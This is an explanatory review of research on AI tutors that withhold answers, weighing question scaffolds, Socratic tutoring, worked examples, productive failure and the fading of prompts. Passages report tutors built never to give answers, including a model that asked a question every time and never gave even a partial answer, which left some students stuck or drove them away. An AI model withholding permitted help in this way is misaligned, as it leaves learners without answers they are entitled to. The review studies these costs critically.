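Designers can have the tutor always require the scaffold, drop it after the student makes an attempt, let the student choose a mode, or involve the teacher. None of the studies here compares all four options, but the evidence is weakest for always requiring the scaffold.

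A tutoring model that withholds the answer can't stop students from getting it elsewhere. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot used in a course of about fifteen students. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". Baker and colleagues had warned of an "arms race" in which students find a way around each new obstacle, while the obstacles hinder classmates who were using the help properly.

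A tutor that refuses to solve the problem can also lose students who are trying. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* covers 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor instructed never to give the solution. In one in five sessions, the student left within ten messages, before doing any of the calculation. These students mostly got stuck at the start, where the tutor asked which concepts applied. Even after they moved on to planning a solution, their next exchange returned to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% for students who reached the calculation.

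A simple ban on answers makes such loops more likely. The researchers took 150 points where students had got stuck and told GPT-5.6 to guide the student without giving the answer. It asked a question every time and never gave even a partial answer. The chemistry tutor, which had much more detailed instructions but ran on an older model, had given a hint or partial answer in 39% of the same cases.

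**Giving way after an attempt** has better support. In the same chemistry sessions, students who were still stuck after one of the tutor's prepared questions gave a correct answer next 28% of the time if the tutor asked another, and 40% of the time if it dealt with their mistake. This doesn't prove that dealing with the mistake helped, since a student who has made a definite mistake may be closer to the answer than one who has written "idk". But the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for the kind of difficulty. The tutor can also give way gradually, by correcting the error, then working through one small step, and giving the full answer only if that fails.

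Students will fake attempts if the scaffold requires them, just as they used to enter one number after another. A language model can judge whether an attempt makes sense, which should make faking harder. The designer also has to decide what counts as an attempt. If only answers to the tutor's question count, a student who asks why the molecules spread out gets no credit, even though that question is a better contribution than most answers. A question scaffold should accept a specific question as well as a guess.

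**Letting students choose a mode** respects those who know what they need and lets teachers see what they choose. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when strict guardrails drive students to ChatGPT, teachers can no longer see what those students ask for. If a student requests every solution in the course's own tool, the teacher could notice and offer help.

The students who most need a scaffold may be the least likely to choose it. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), one university teacher expects that students who want to learn "will engage regardless of mode" and that the others will switch to a model that gives answers. Five teachers in the study wanted guardrails by default for writing tasks and programming quizzes. Five teachers and four students preferred direct answers for looking up and summarising information. A default that depends on the task seems better than one mode for everything,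 because students can still leave it but have to choose to.

Restricting the tool doesn't teach students to limit their own use of AI either. In a programming course pilot, *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) found that a scaffolded tool made students more confident and more aware of how much they relied on AI. But the strongest students had their own rules for when to use AI, which they hadn't learned from the tool or the course.

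**Involving the teacher** can reduce what students gain by going around the scaffold. Baker reports that students typically resume gaming the system as soon as the teacher who told them to stop walks away. Assessment has a longer-lasting effect. In the course with the Socratic chatbot, students defend their work in a one-to-one conversation with the instructor, so an answer they can't explain is worth little. This takes a lot of staff time in a large course, but short conversations with a sample of students might have some of the same effect.

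Teachers can also read the chats, as instructors could through a dashboard in Farooque and colleagues' course. This helps them find students who are stuck, but students who know their teacher is reading may ask less freely. A dashboard would give teachers most of what they need if it showed where students got stuck and how often they asked for solutions, but not the wording of their questions.

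## When is it better to give the answer?

It is better to give the answer when the student has little chance of working it out, or when working it out would teach them little. A 14-year-old who asks what "dense" means needs a definition, because a student can't deduce what people have agreed to call something. The same student may well be able to work out why a full bottle cracks in the freezer. Most school questions fall between these two, and researchers have long disagreed about how a tutor should handle them.

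Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to *Assistance dilemma*, a short explanation by the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, students who get little help have to build the knowledge themselves, but may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. Students who get a lot of help are given information they would not have come up with, but may pay less attention and soon forget it. More help therefore doesn't always lead to more learning, and LearnLab expects stronger students to need less help.

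The arguments for giving students the answer apply more strongly to a Socratic tutor than to a question scaffold, because a tutor can explain why ice floats and still leave the student with a question about candle wax.

### Cognitive load and worked examples

The case for giving the answer rests mainly on cognitive load theory, which the Australian psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Familiar material takes up less of this capacity, because long-term memory stores it in larger patterns. A physicist treats "less dense than water" as a single idea, while a beginner has to keep track of a weight, a volume, the ratio between them and the same ratio for water. Searching for a solution uses the same capacity, so a beginner may have little left for learning from the result.

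Sweller and colleagues showed this with number puzzles in 1982. University students had to turn one number into another, and at each move they could only multiply by 3 or subtract a fixed number. If the fixed number is 29, for example, 15 becomes 19 in four moves (15 → 45 → 16 → 48 → 19). Alternating the two operations solved every puzzle. The students solved nearly all of them, but very few noticed the pattern. A student could likewise answer every question a Socratic tutor asks about ice without seeing how the answers fit together.

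The theory predicts that beginners will learn more efficiently by studying a solved problem than by solving it themselves. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested it with school students who were learning to rearrange algebraic equations. Some students solved every practice problem. Others alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a similar problem, and they finished practising in about a sixth of the time. On a later test, they solved similar problems faster and made about half as many mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

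Giving students the answer sometimes saves them time and effort but doesn't help them learn more. *Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared worked examples in chemistry with examples that contained errors, problems with help from tutoring software, and problems without such help. Students learned about equally well from all four, but worked examples took the least time and mental effort. A follow-up experiment with less feedback had the same result.

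### When examples stop helping

Help that benefits beginners can become useless or harmful as they learn more, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. When students who already know the method are given a full solution, they have to read it and match it against what they know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing new.

Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller (2001) followed trade apprentices who were learning to write programs for electrical relay circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. This advantage disappeared after further training, and eventually they learned more from solving problems.

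The effect doesn't always appear. McLaren and colleagues looked for it in their chemistry study and found that which materials helped students most did not depend on their prior knowledge. The students in one course may not differ enough in knowledge for the effect to show. Still, the apprentices' results are a reason to be wary of any tutor with a fixed style, since a student may stop needing the same kind of explanation within a couple of months.

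### The dispute over guidance

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark used findings like these to criticize discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry learning. They argued that all these methods leave students to find essential information themselves, which overloads beginners and can leave them with misconceptions. They also rejected the idea that students should learn science by working as scientists do, because scientists already have the knowledge to make sense of what they find.

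An experiment by Klahr and Nigam (2004) is among the strongest evidence for explaining directly. About 100 third and fourth graders learned to design fair tests with balls and ramps. To find out whether steepness matters, for example, a child should change only the steepness. Half of the children watched an adult set up good and bad tests and explain the difference. The rest designed their own tests without feedback. Of the children who heard the explanations, 77% mastered the skill, compared with 23% of the others. Children who had mastered it through explanation later judged science fair posters as well as those who had mastered it on their own.

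This result matters for question scaffolds because a fair test is a way of checking an answer. Students may learn faster how to check a chatbot's claims if someone shows them first.

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that problem-based and inquiry learning are not minimally guided. Teachers using these methods break up complex tasks, prompt students to explain their reasoning, and give short explanations when students need them. This support reduces cognitive load, so cognitive load theory isn't evidence against these methods. Sweller and his co-authors answered that researchers should test such methods by changing one feature at a time, which comparisons of whole teaching programmes rarely do.

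The reply successfully defends well-supported inquiry lessons, but it also accepts that beginners need a lot of guidance. No sensible tutoring model gives as little help as the children with the ramps received when they worked alone. Koedinger accepts that direct instruction is sometimes better than discovery, but says that active learning does better in other settings. In his view, which works better often depends on whether students need less to think about or a challenge that makes them construct the knowledge themselves. That leaves open whether an explanation should come before or after the student tries the problem.

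### Productive failure

Manu Kapur developed productive failure, the method that Puech and colleagues had their tutoring model follow. Students attempt a problem first, and the teacher explains the new concept only afterwards. In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll (2023) describe a 2012 experiment with 133 ninth graders in Singapore. The students saw how many goals three footballers had scored in each of 20 years, and had 40 minutes to invent a formula showing who was most consistent. The players had the same average and range, so these obvious measures couldn't distinguish them.

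The students got no guidance during those 40 minutes. The groups produced an average of about six solutions each, but none arrived at the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The teacher then compared their ideas and taught them the standard formula. Other classes had the same teacher and the same number of lessons, but learned the formula from worked examples before trying the football problem.

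On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first were better at explaining why the formula works and at adapting it to a kind of problem they hadn't studied. They were no worse at calculating. But the experiment compared whole classes, which may have differed in other ways, and it didn't test whether the advantage lasted.

Kapur and Roll also summarise a meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur (2021), which combined 166 comparisons with over 12,000 participants. Trying problems before instruction improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations, and by up to 0.58 when lessons followed Kapur's principles closely. It made no difference to procedural skill. Children in grades 2 to 5 tended to learn more when instruction came first, as did students learning general skills such as how to design a fair test. This agrees with the ramp experiment.

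The average may be too favourable because Sinha and Kapur looked for studies mainly among articles that cited Kapur's work, and about half of the comparisons did not randomly assign students. Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, found benefits from trying problems first and from lessons that built on typical student solutions. But Loibl and Leuders (2024) found neither benefit when they tried the approach with Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities using new evidence).

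Even if the average is right, it is weak evidence for a Socratic tutor, because students in these lessons struggle without guiding questions and then get a full explanation. Kapur and Roll stress that the struggle is effective only when direct instruction follows, so they recommend delaying the information rather than withholding it. They also advise teachers to save the method for three to five key ideas a semester.

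To teach density through productive failure, a tutoring model could list the weights and volumes of eight objects, state which ones float, and ask the student for a rule that predicts this. The student could see from the list that neither weight nor volume alone is enough. Asking for a quick guess about ice before explaining it takes much less time, but it doesn't give the student several ideas to compare, so we can learn little about it from the productive failure results.

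### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a tutor should ask or tell depends partly on how likely the student is to succeed. The numbers below are invented to show how the choice works:

- If the tutor asks and the student succeeds, the student gains 6 units of learning in 3 minutes.
- If the tutor asks and the student fails, the student gains 1 unit in 5 minutes.
- If the tutor tells, the student gains 2 units in 2 minutes, or 1 unit a minute.

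Let p be the probability that the student succeeds. On average, asking yields 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p units and takes 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p minutes. The learning per minute is therefore:

**(1 + 5p) / (5 − 2p)**

Asking is better than telling when 1 + 5p > 5 − 2p, which means p must be greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

| Tutor's choice | Units of learning | Minutes | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
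| Ask, p = 20% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| Ask, p = 40% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| Ask, p = 57% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| Ask, p = 80% | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.47 |
| Tell | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

A student with a 40% chance of answering correctly learns more from being asked the question than from reading an explanation, but more slowly. The better choice depends on what the student would do with the time an explanation saves. The tutor should explain if the student has ten more problems to do, but ask if the student would otherwise stop studying.

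Koedinger and colleagues published a model of this kind in 2008. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, give its general form:

**L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]**

L is the efficiency of learning and P is the probability of success. Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure, and Sc and Fc are their costs, such as time. The invented example sets Sb to 6, Fb to 1, Sc to 3 and Fc to 5.

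The published model also covers amounts of help between asking and telling. More help makes success more likely but usually reduces what the student gains from it, so a medium amount may be best. Suppose a hint raises the student's chance of success from 40% to 80% but lowers the benefit of success from 6 units to 5. The student then gains an average of 4.2 units in 3.4 minutes, or 1.24 a minute, which is more than with either telling or asking without a hint. Pavlik and Koedinger report that such a model could already predict the best time between practice attempts, but they were still working on one for choosing between examples and problems.

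Both calculations leave out any benefit from practice in asking questions. If that practice were worth one extra unit to the student, the threshold would fall from 57% to 43%. A Socratic tutor wouldn't necessarily provide this benefit, because its students mostly answer questions rather than ask them, but a tutor that explained the answer and then mentioned candle wax might provide it.

Gains from teaching students to seek help may also be hard to achieve. In Roll, Aleven and colleagues' *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, software that taught students how to seek help didn't improve their learning of the subject or their help-seeking as measured by a paper test.

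### Other costs of withholding

The tutor's questions take time even when they work, and in the fencing experiment they nearly doubled the length of practice. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026), Cohn, Rayala and colleagues warn that students skilled at manipulating language models may get frustrated when a tutor doesn't answer immediately. A student who then gives up loses both the answer and the rest of the session.

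A tutor that tries to help a student succeed without giving the answer may ask easier and easier questions until the student can hardly get them wrong. Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, called this the Topaze effect, after a play by Marcel Pagnol. In the play, a schoolmaster dictates a sentence about sheep and pronounces the normally silent plural "s" so that the pupil will write it. The pupil can then get the spelling right without thinking about plurals.

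A Socratic tutor does much the same if it asks, "The ice weighs the same but takes up more room, so is it more dense or less dense?" A student who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The tutor has already done most of the reasoning, and a direct explanation would have been quicker and clearer.

Always withholding the answer can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. With the invented numbers, a tutor that always asks gives a student with an 80% chance of success 1.47 units a minute and a student with a 20% chance only 0.43. A tutor that always tells gives them both 1 unit a minute, which holds the stronger student back.

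### Between asking and telling

With graded hints, the tutor starts with a vague hint, then gives more specific ones, and finally gives the answer. McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* describes a study of college students in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Some worked with almost no help, others got feedback on their mistakes and could ask for hints, and the rest followed a set series of steps. Students who could ask for hints did best on questions about concepts, but no better than the others on problems like those they had practised. The benefit was clearest for students who already knew more, perhaps because they were better at deciding when to use a hint. Weaker students may therefore need the tutor to offer help before they ask.

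The effect of hints is hard to measure because students tend to use them when they are struggling. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the help in a tutoring system in three ways. Two suggested that it harmed learning. The third, which the researchers considered the strongest, suggested that it helped with both the current problem and later ones. Low scores among students who used many hints are therefore weak evidence against the hints.

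Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* that some students who click straight through to the final hint are using the answer as a worked example rather than gaming the system. Their model used response times to distinguish good use of these answers from bad, and it predicted how much students learned. A tutoring model could also use response times to decide whether to follow an answer with a question, although a long pause may just mean that the student has left the room.

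A tutor can also require an attempt before it gives the answer. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, Roll, Baker and colleagues followed 38 high school students who used a geometry tutor for two months. On steps where students knew little, those who tried and failed tended to do better on later steps than those who asked for help. This seems to contradict the worked-example research, but a hint about one step may be less useful to a beginner than a complete solution. Students who were willing to try may also have been more motivated. It is reasonable to require one honest attempt, but the study doesn't justify making a student fail repeatedly.

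Another option is to give the answer and then check whether the student can use it. The best evidence for this comes from research on self-explanation, in which students explain new material to themselves. Chi and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth graders explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the text twice. The students who explained it learned more. The experiment was small, and those students may also have spent longer on the text, but later studies of worked examples support the same approach.

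After explaining why ice floats on water, a tutor could say, "Ice sinks in pure alcohol. What does that tell you about alcohol?" The student can't copy the answer from the explanation, and has to apply the idea of density to conclude that alcohol is less dense than ice. The student also knows enough to ask a good question, such as whether ice would float in a mixture of alcohol and water. Explaining first and then asking the student to apply the explanation seems the most suitable policy for a question scaffold, because it helps beginners understand without making them passive.

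### Adapting to what the student knows

The tutor can also choose how much to help by estimating what each student knows. Pavlik and Koedinger cite research by Salden, Renkl, Aleven and colleagues, who added worked examples to a geometry tutor. The tutor replaced the examples with problems as each student showed they understood them. In a laboratory and a classroom experiment, these students learned more than students whose examples disappeared on a fixed schedule or who only solved problems. This is good evidence for adapting support. However, the large review of scaffolding software found no average advantage for it, so adapting may only be worthwhile when the software measures the right thing.

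A common mistake would be to measure only whether help gets the student through the current question. Schmucker (2025) studied programs that learn to choose between types of help, such as hints and definitions of keywords. No single type was always best, and the help that worked best when students retried a question was not always best for later ones. A tutor that optimises for immediate success could therefore reveal too much of the answer.

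Cohn and colleagues tried adaptive support using Inquizzitor, a GPT-4o tutor, with 104 sixth graders in Nashville during a three-week project on rainwater runoff. The tutor graded each student's written work using a scoring guide and saved the evidence for the grade. It then used this record to help the student do slightly more than they could alone, and updated the record as the student replied.

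The grades agreed closely with those of human experts, but the tutor was less good at acting on them. Another language model judged that the tutor's first message suited the student's level in 59% to 66% of conversations, depending on the assignment. The share of first messages that missed the student's level fell from 30% on the first assignment to 5% on the last, but about a third of those on the last assignment dealt with something the student had already mastered. More than half of the tutor's messages did not suggest a next step. Students mostly liked the tutor, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether adapting the help improved learning.

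A chatbot without such records can still make a rough estimate. Under the invented numbers, it only has to judge whether the student's chance of succeeding is above or below 57%, and the student's last few answers may be enough for that. The student's question also helps. A student who asks, "Why do the molecules spread out?" has probably understood that ice takes up more room. One who writes, "I don't get it" may need the whole explanation again in simpler words.

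## Do better questioning habits last when the scaffold is removed?

Better questioning habits may last for a few weeks after the scaffold is removed, but only a handful of studies provide evidence, and they disagree. Whether the habits last matters because students will ask most of their questions outside the tutoring model. A school can require the model for homework, but the same students have ordinary chatbots on their phones and will probably use one at work. A scaffold that works only while it is switched on may still be useful in a science lesson, but it won't help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a medicine or a loan.

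In most trials of tutoring models, researchers take the model away and test students on the subject. To test whether a habit of asking lasts, they have to leave the model in place, remove only the scaffold, and look at what students type next.

### Two tutors in a robotics course

Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, tested this in a graduate course on mobile robots at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. Both tutors ran on GPT-5 and could search the course's slides, forum answers, exercises and solutions.

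The prompt-refinement tutor gave no help until the student had asked properly:

1. The student sends a prompt.
2. The tutor checks whether the prompt is clear and specific, and whether it shows the student's own reasoning or asks a focused question about a concept.
3. If the prompt fails either check, the tutor gives brief feedback and suggests two better prompts.
4. The student picks one of these or rewrites the original.
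5. Once a prompt passes, the tutor answers it.

A student who typed "write the path planner" might get the suggestion "I think the robot should try the nearest square first. Why could that lead it into a dead end?"

The Socratic tutor accepted any prompt but replied with an open question, such as "How will your robot decide which square to try next?" When the student answered, the tutor asked another question to move the reasoning forward. It did this throughout the session instead of giving solutions.

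The prompt-refinement tutor is a question scaffold because it works on the student's questions, while the Socratic tutor mostly asks its own. If students learn to ask by practising asking, the prompt-refinement tutor should have the more lasting effect.

In each lab, students took a short test, programmed for 75 minutes with the tutor available, and took another test. In the first session, those with the Socratic tutor did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the programming tasks. The gap was gone by the second session. The two groups learned about equally well in the first two sessions, but in the third the Socratic group gained 0.72 standard deviations more between the tests. The two groups' prompts in that session did not differ in what they asked for or in how well students worded them.

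For the next three weeks, students worked on a project in teams of four. They could use a version of the course chatbot that had the same materials but neither tutor's restrictions, and 52 did. Brender and colleagues sorted these students by the prompts they relied on most:

| Main type of prompt in the project | Had the Socratic tutor | Had the prompt-refinement tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Well-worded requests for explanations | 13 | 4 |
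| Well-worded requests for code | 14 | 11 |
| Poorly worded requests to fix errors | 2 | 8 |

Forty-five percent of the students from the Socratic group mainly tried to understand the material, compared with 17% of the others. Teams with more students who mainly tried to understand the material also did better in a 45-minute oral exam than teams with more students who mostly asked for fixes.

This is rare evidence that a tutor's questions can carry over into the questions students ask later. One possible reason is that the prompt-refinement tutor did too much of the students' work for them. In the third session, students copied 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. The Socratic tutor offered nothing to copy, so its students had to put their own reasoning into words.

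Students with the prompt-refinement tutor nevertheless gave it higher ratings for helping them learn (by 0.5 standard deviations) and for helping them write useful prompts (by 0.6). If the course had chosen a tutor based on these ratings, it would have chosen the one with the worse results.

### How far to trust the result

The evidence for a learning gain is weak. The gain appeared in only one of three sessions. In that session, the Socratic group started 0.52 standard deviations behind and was only about 0.2 ahead on the second test. A group that scores low by chance tends to move back towards the average on the next test, which could account for part of the gain. The two tests also used different kinds of question, so the gain measures the change in the groups' relative positions, not how much either group learned.

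The counts from the project have other weaknesses. Students volunteered for the study and were paid, and the lab analysis covers only the 66 of the 172 enrolled who came to the third session. Some may have stopped coming because they disliked their tutor. Students then chose whether to use the project chatbot, so the original random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike. They also worked in teams, and a student who took on the debugging would naturally ask about errors.

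The most serious gap is that nobody used a plain chatbot during the labs. Without that comparison, the difference between thirteen and four could mean that the Socratic tutor taught students to ask for explanations, that the prompt-refinement tutor made its students worse at asking, or both. Students who used the prompt-refinement tutor may have come to expect it to improve their wording, and then no longer had that help.

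The oral exam results are inconclusive because students who ask for explanations may already be more interested in the course, and their teams would probably do well whatever they typed. Teams with more chatbot users also did better, regardless of which tutor those students had used in the labs.

### When the habit disappeared

A year earlier, the same team had compared a scaffold with a plain chatbot and found no lasting effect. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025), 26 robotics students filled in a form before each request to ChatGPT. They chose whether they wanted to understand something, write code or fix an error, then gave details, and the form combined their answers into one prompt. Another 32 students used ChatGPT without the form. After two labs, the form was removed, and all the students used ChatGPT freely in a third.

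While the form was in place, students who used it made clear requests for code more often and wrote a larger share of their prompts themselves instead of pasting text. Neither difference remained in the third lab. The groups did equally well on the tasks and the tests throughout.

Many students saw no point in the form, and some said they already had their own ways of working with ChatGPT. When asked what they wanted to use in future, 60% chose only ChatGPT and 12% chose only the form. In the second lab, 46% of students with the form sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of those without it. One student, however, reported learning to write better prompts and planned to keep doing so.

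The study is too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. Even the improvement with the form was one of several comparisons and barely statistically significant (p = 0.036), so the habit may have been weak to begin with.

A larger experiment with working adults had a more encouraging result. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, some of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft, using on-screen controls that the AI generated to suit each request. Everyone wrote the second brief without these controls.

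Those who had used the controls wrote better briefs in both tasks, and in the second they still gave the AI clearer goals and divided up the work better. They also remembered more about the topics three days later. Like the EPFL students with the Socratic tutor, they rated the more effective tool as less helpful.

But the second task came in the same session, when the controls were still fresh. Writing instructions for a brief also differs from asking questions about something one wants to understand. The experiment shows that people can carry a way of prompting from one task to the next, but not whether they would still do so a month later. The robotics students with the form apparently didn't carry theirs over between labs.

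### Training the student

Another approach is to teach the habit directly, so that it doesn't depend on a particular interface. The effects of the two-hour workshop for French students were still visible two days later, when they used a model that gave no reminders. *Metacognitive training and AI-based Socratic scaffolding in pre-service teachers’ reflective practice* describes a similar difference between trainee teachers with and without metacognitive training, who all used the same AI interface. Those without the training commonly asked for definitions, judgements or finished improvement plans, while those with it more often proposed competing explanations and asked the AI to criticise their reasoning.

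Work with younger children gives a reason for caution. Abdelghani, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive environments for training children’s curiosity through the practice of metacognitive skills*, tried out a programme of eight 45-minute sessions with 15 children aged eight to ten. Four sessions used short videos to explain motivation, curiosity and metacognition. In two more, the children read texts and practised a four-step routine with animated characters:

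- identify something they didn't know
- guess the answer
- ask a question about it
- decide whether what they found had answered it

Afterwards the children were better at judging which of their quiz answers were right, and they asked more questions that went beyond a text. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test twice.

Abdelghani's doctoral thesis extended this work. Desvaux and colleagues report that the training again made children better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, but that this gain had disappeared by a later test. They also report that the children became better at starting an inquiry and forming questions, but give no delayed result for these skills. A child could keep the habit of asking questions but get worse at noticing when one is needed, and might then ask "why?" after every answer, including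 those they already understand.

The thesis summary in Université de Bordeaux's *Phd defense on 03-09-2024* (2024) covers more than 150 pupils aged 9 to 11 across several kinds of training. It identifies the short duration as a particular limitation and calls for longer programmes. Desvaux and colleagues similarly observe that, across the wider field, few programmes have shown lasting effects on how students direct their own learning in everyday settings, and that metacognitive skills seldom transfer to other subjects unless the training explicitly covers transfer.

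### Questions that change without a scaffold

Students' questions may also change over a semester when nothing prompts them to ask. Jill Watson, a teaching assistant program from Georgia Tech, answers questions using a language model and the course's materials. *Can an AI Partner Empower Learners to Ask Critical Questions?*, a 2025 study by Maiti and Goel, covers more than 5,500 questions that students asked Jill Watson over three semesters in two educational settings. Software rated each question on a scale whose lowest level is recalling facts. The share of higher-order questions rose as students kept using the assistant.

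This could mean that having a patient source of answers is enough to improve students' questions. But an earlier paper, *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Maiti and Goel, 2024), points to other explanations. In spring 2024, only 34% of the 223 students in a course on artificial intelligence used Jill Watson, and about 10% used it more than 20 times. Any trend with sustained use therefore depends heavily on a small and probably keen group. Higher-order questions in that course also peaked in exam weeks, when students had more difficult material to revise.

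The share of higher-order questions also depended heavily on the course, at about 41% in the artificial intelligence course and 17% in a cognitive science course. The scale is generous too, since it counts "What is the difference between control knowledge and heuristics?" as analysis, although a student could copy the answer from a textbook.

Neither paper had a comparison group, and the students kept their access to the assistant, so the data can't show whether a habit lasts after the scaffold is removed. They do show why a rise in good questions during a course is weak evidence that a tutor works, since some of that rise might have happened with a program that only answers questions.

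### How a model could fade its prompts

All the robotics students lost their scaffold at once. A tutor could instead withdraw it gradually. With questions about floating and sinking, it might go through four stages over several weeks:

1. **A cue and a question starter.** "Solid candle wax sinks in melted wax. Can you ask a question that begins with 'why'?"
2. **A cue alone.** "Solid candle wax sinks in melted wax."
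3. **A general reminder.** "What does my answer leave out?"
4. **No prompt.** The tutor answers and stops.

The tutor would move to the next stage once the student regularly asked specific questions, and go back a stage if the student stopped asking them. It would need a record of the student's questions that carried over between chats. It would also have to skip the prompt occasionally from the start, because a student who gets a prompt after every answer can't show that they would have asked without it.

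A student's silence is hard to interpret, however, because it may mean that they have lost interest or that the answer was complete. A tutor that treated every silence as a failure would bring back the prompts for students who no longer needed them. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this difficulty of judging when and how to withdraw support the "fading" problem, and notes that human teachers face it too.

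Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built CoMeT, a programming tutor that addresses part of the problem. It divides each task into the decisions a program depends on, such as whether a fare surcharge applies before or after a discount. For each decision, it first asks the learner to choose and points to where the answer can be found. If the learner doesn't use this help, the tutor adds a specific hint, then works through a similar case. After three failed attempts to help, it makes that decision itself. As soon as the learner uses the help, it returns to the lightest level of support.

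In an experiment, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, one with CoMeT, one with an unrestricted assistant and one with a tutor that only asked questions. They found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor, and it ended up giving the full answer in fewer sessions, one in sixteen compared with one in six.

Learners often didn't reply directly to CoMeT's questions, so Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which it had reduced its help. When the learner's message dealt with the decision at hand, even if not deeply, the tutor tended not to have to make that decision for them later. By the same reasoning, a tutor that is gradually withdrawing its question prompts might count any question about the wax as progress, even a clumsy one.

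CoMeT gradually reduces its hints, but even at the lightest level it still uses a question to prompt the learner at each decision. The experiment also didn't test what learners did afterwards with an ordinary chatbot.

The 2024 pilot with children used a simpler kind of fading. The characters offered ready-made guesses and questions for the first two texts, then only at a child's request for the other six. But they kept prompting each step of the routine, and no other group kept the suggestions throughout. The characters followed a script and didn't use a language model.

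No published study seems to have tested a language-model tutor that gradually stops prompting students to ask questions. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of personalised AI in computing education, describes fading matched to each learner as possible with language models. Existing tutoring records may not help much. The data in *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026), for instance, don't identify individual students, so researchers can't follow a student from one problem to the next. In earlier teaching software, fading had no benefit on average for learning the subject, but that finding doesn't cover asking questions.
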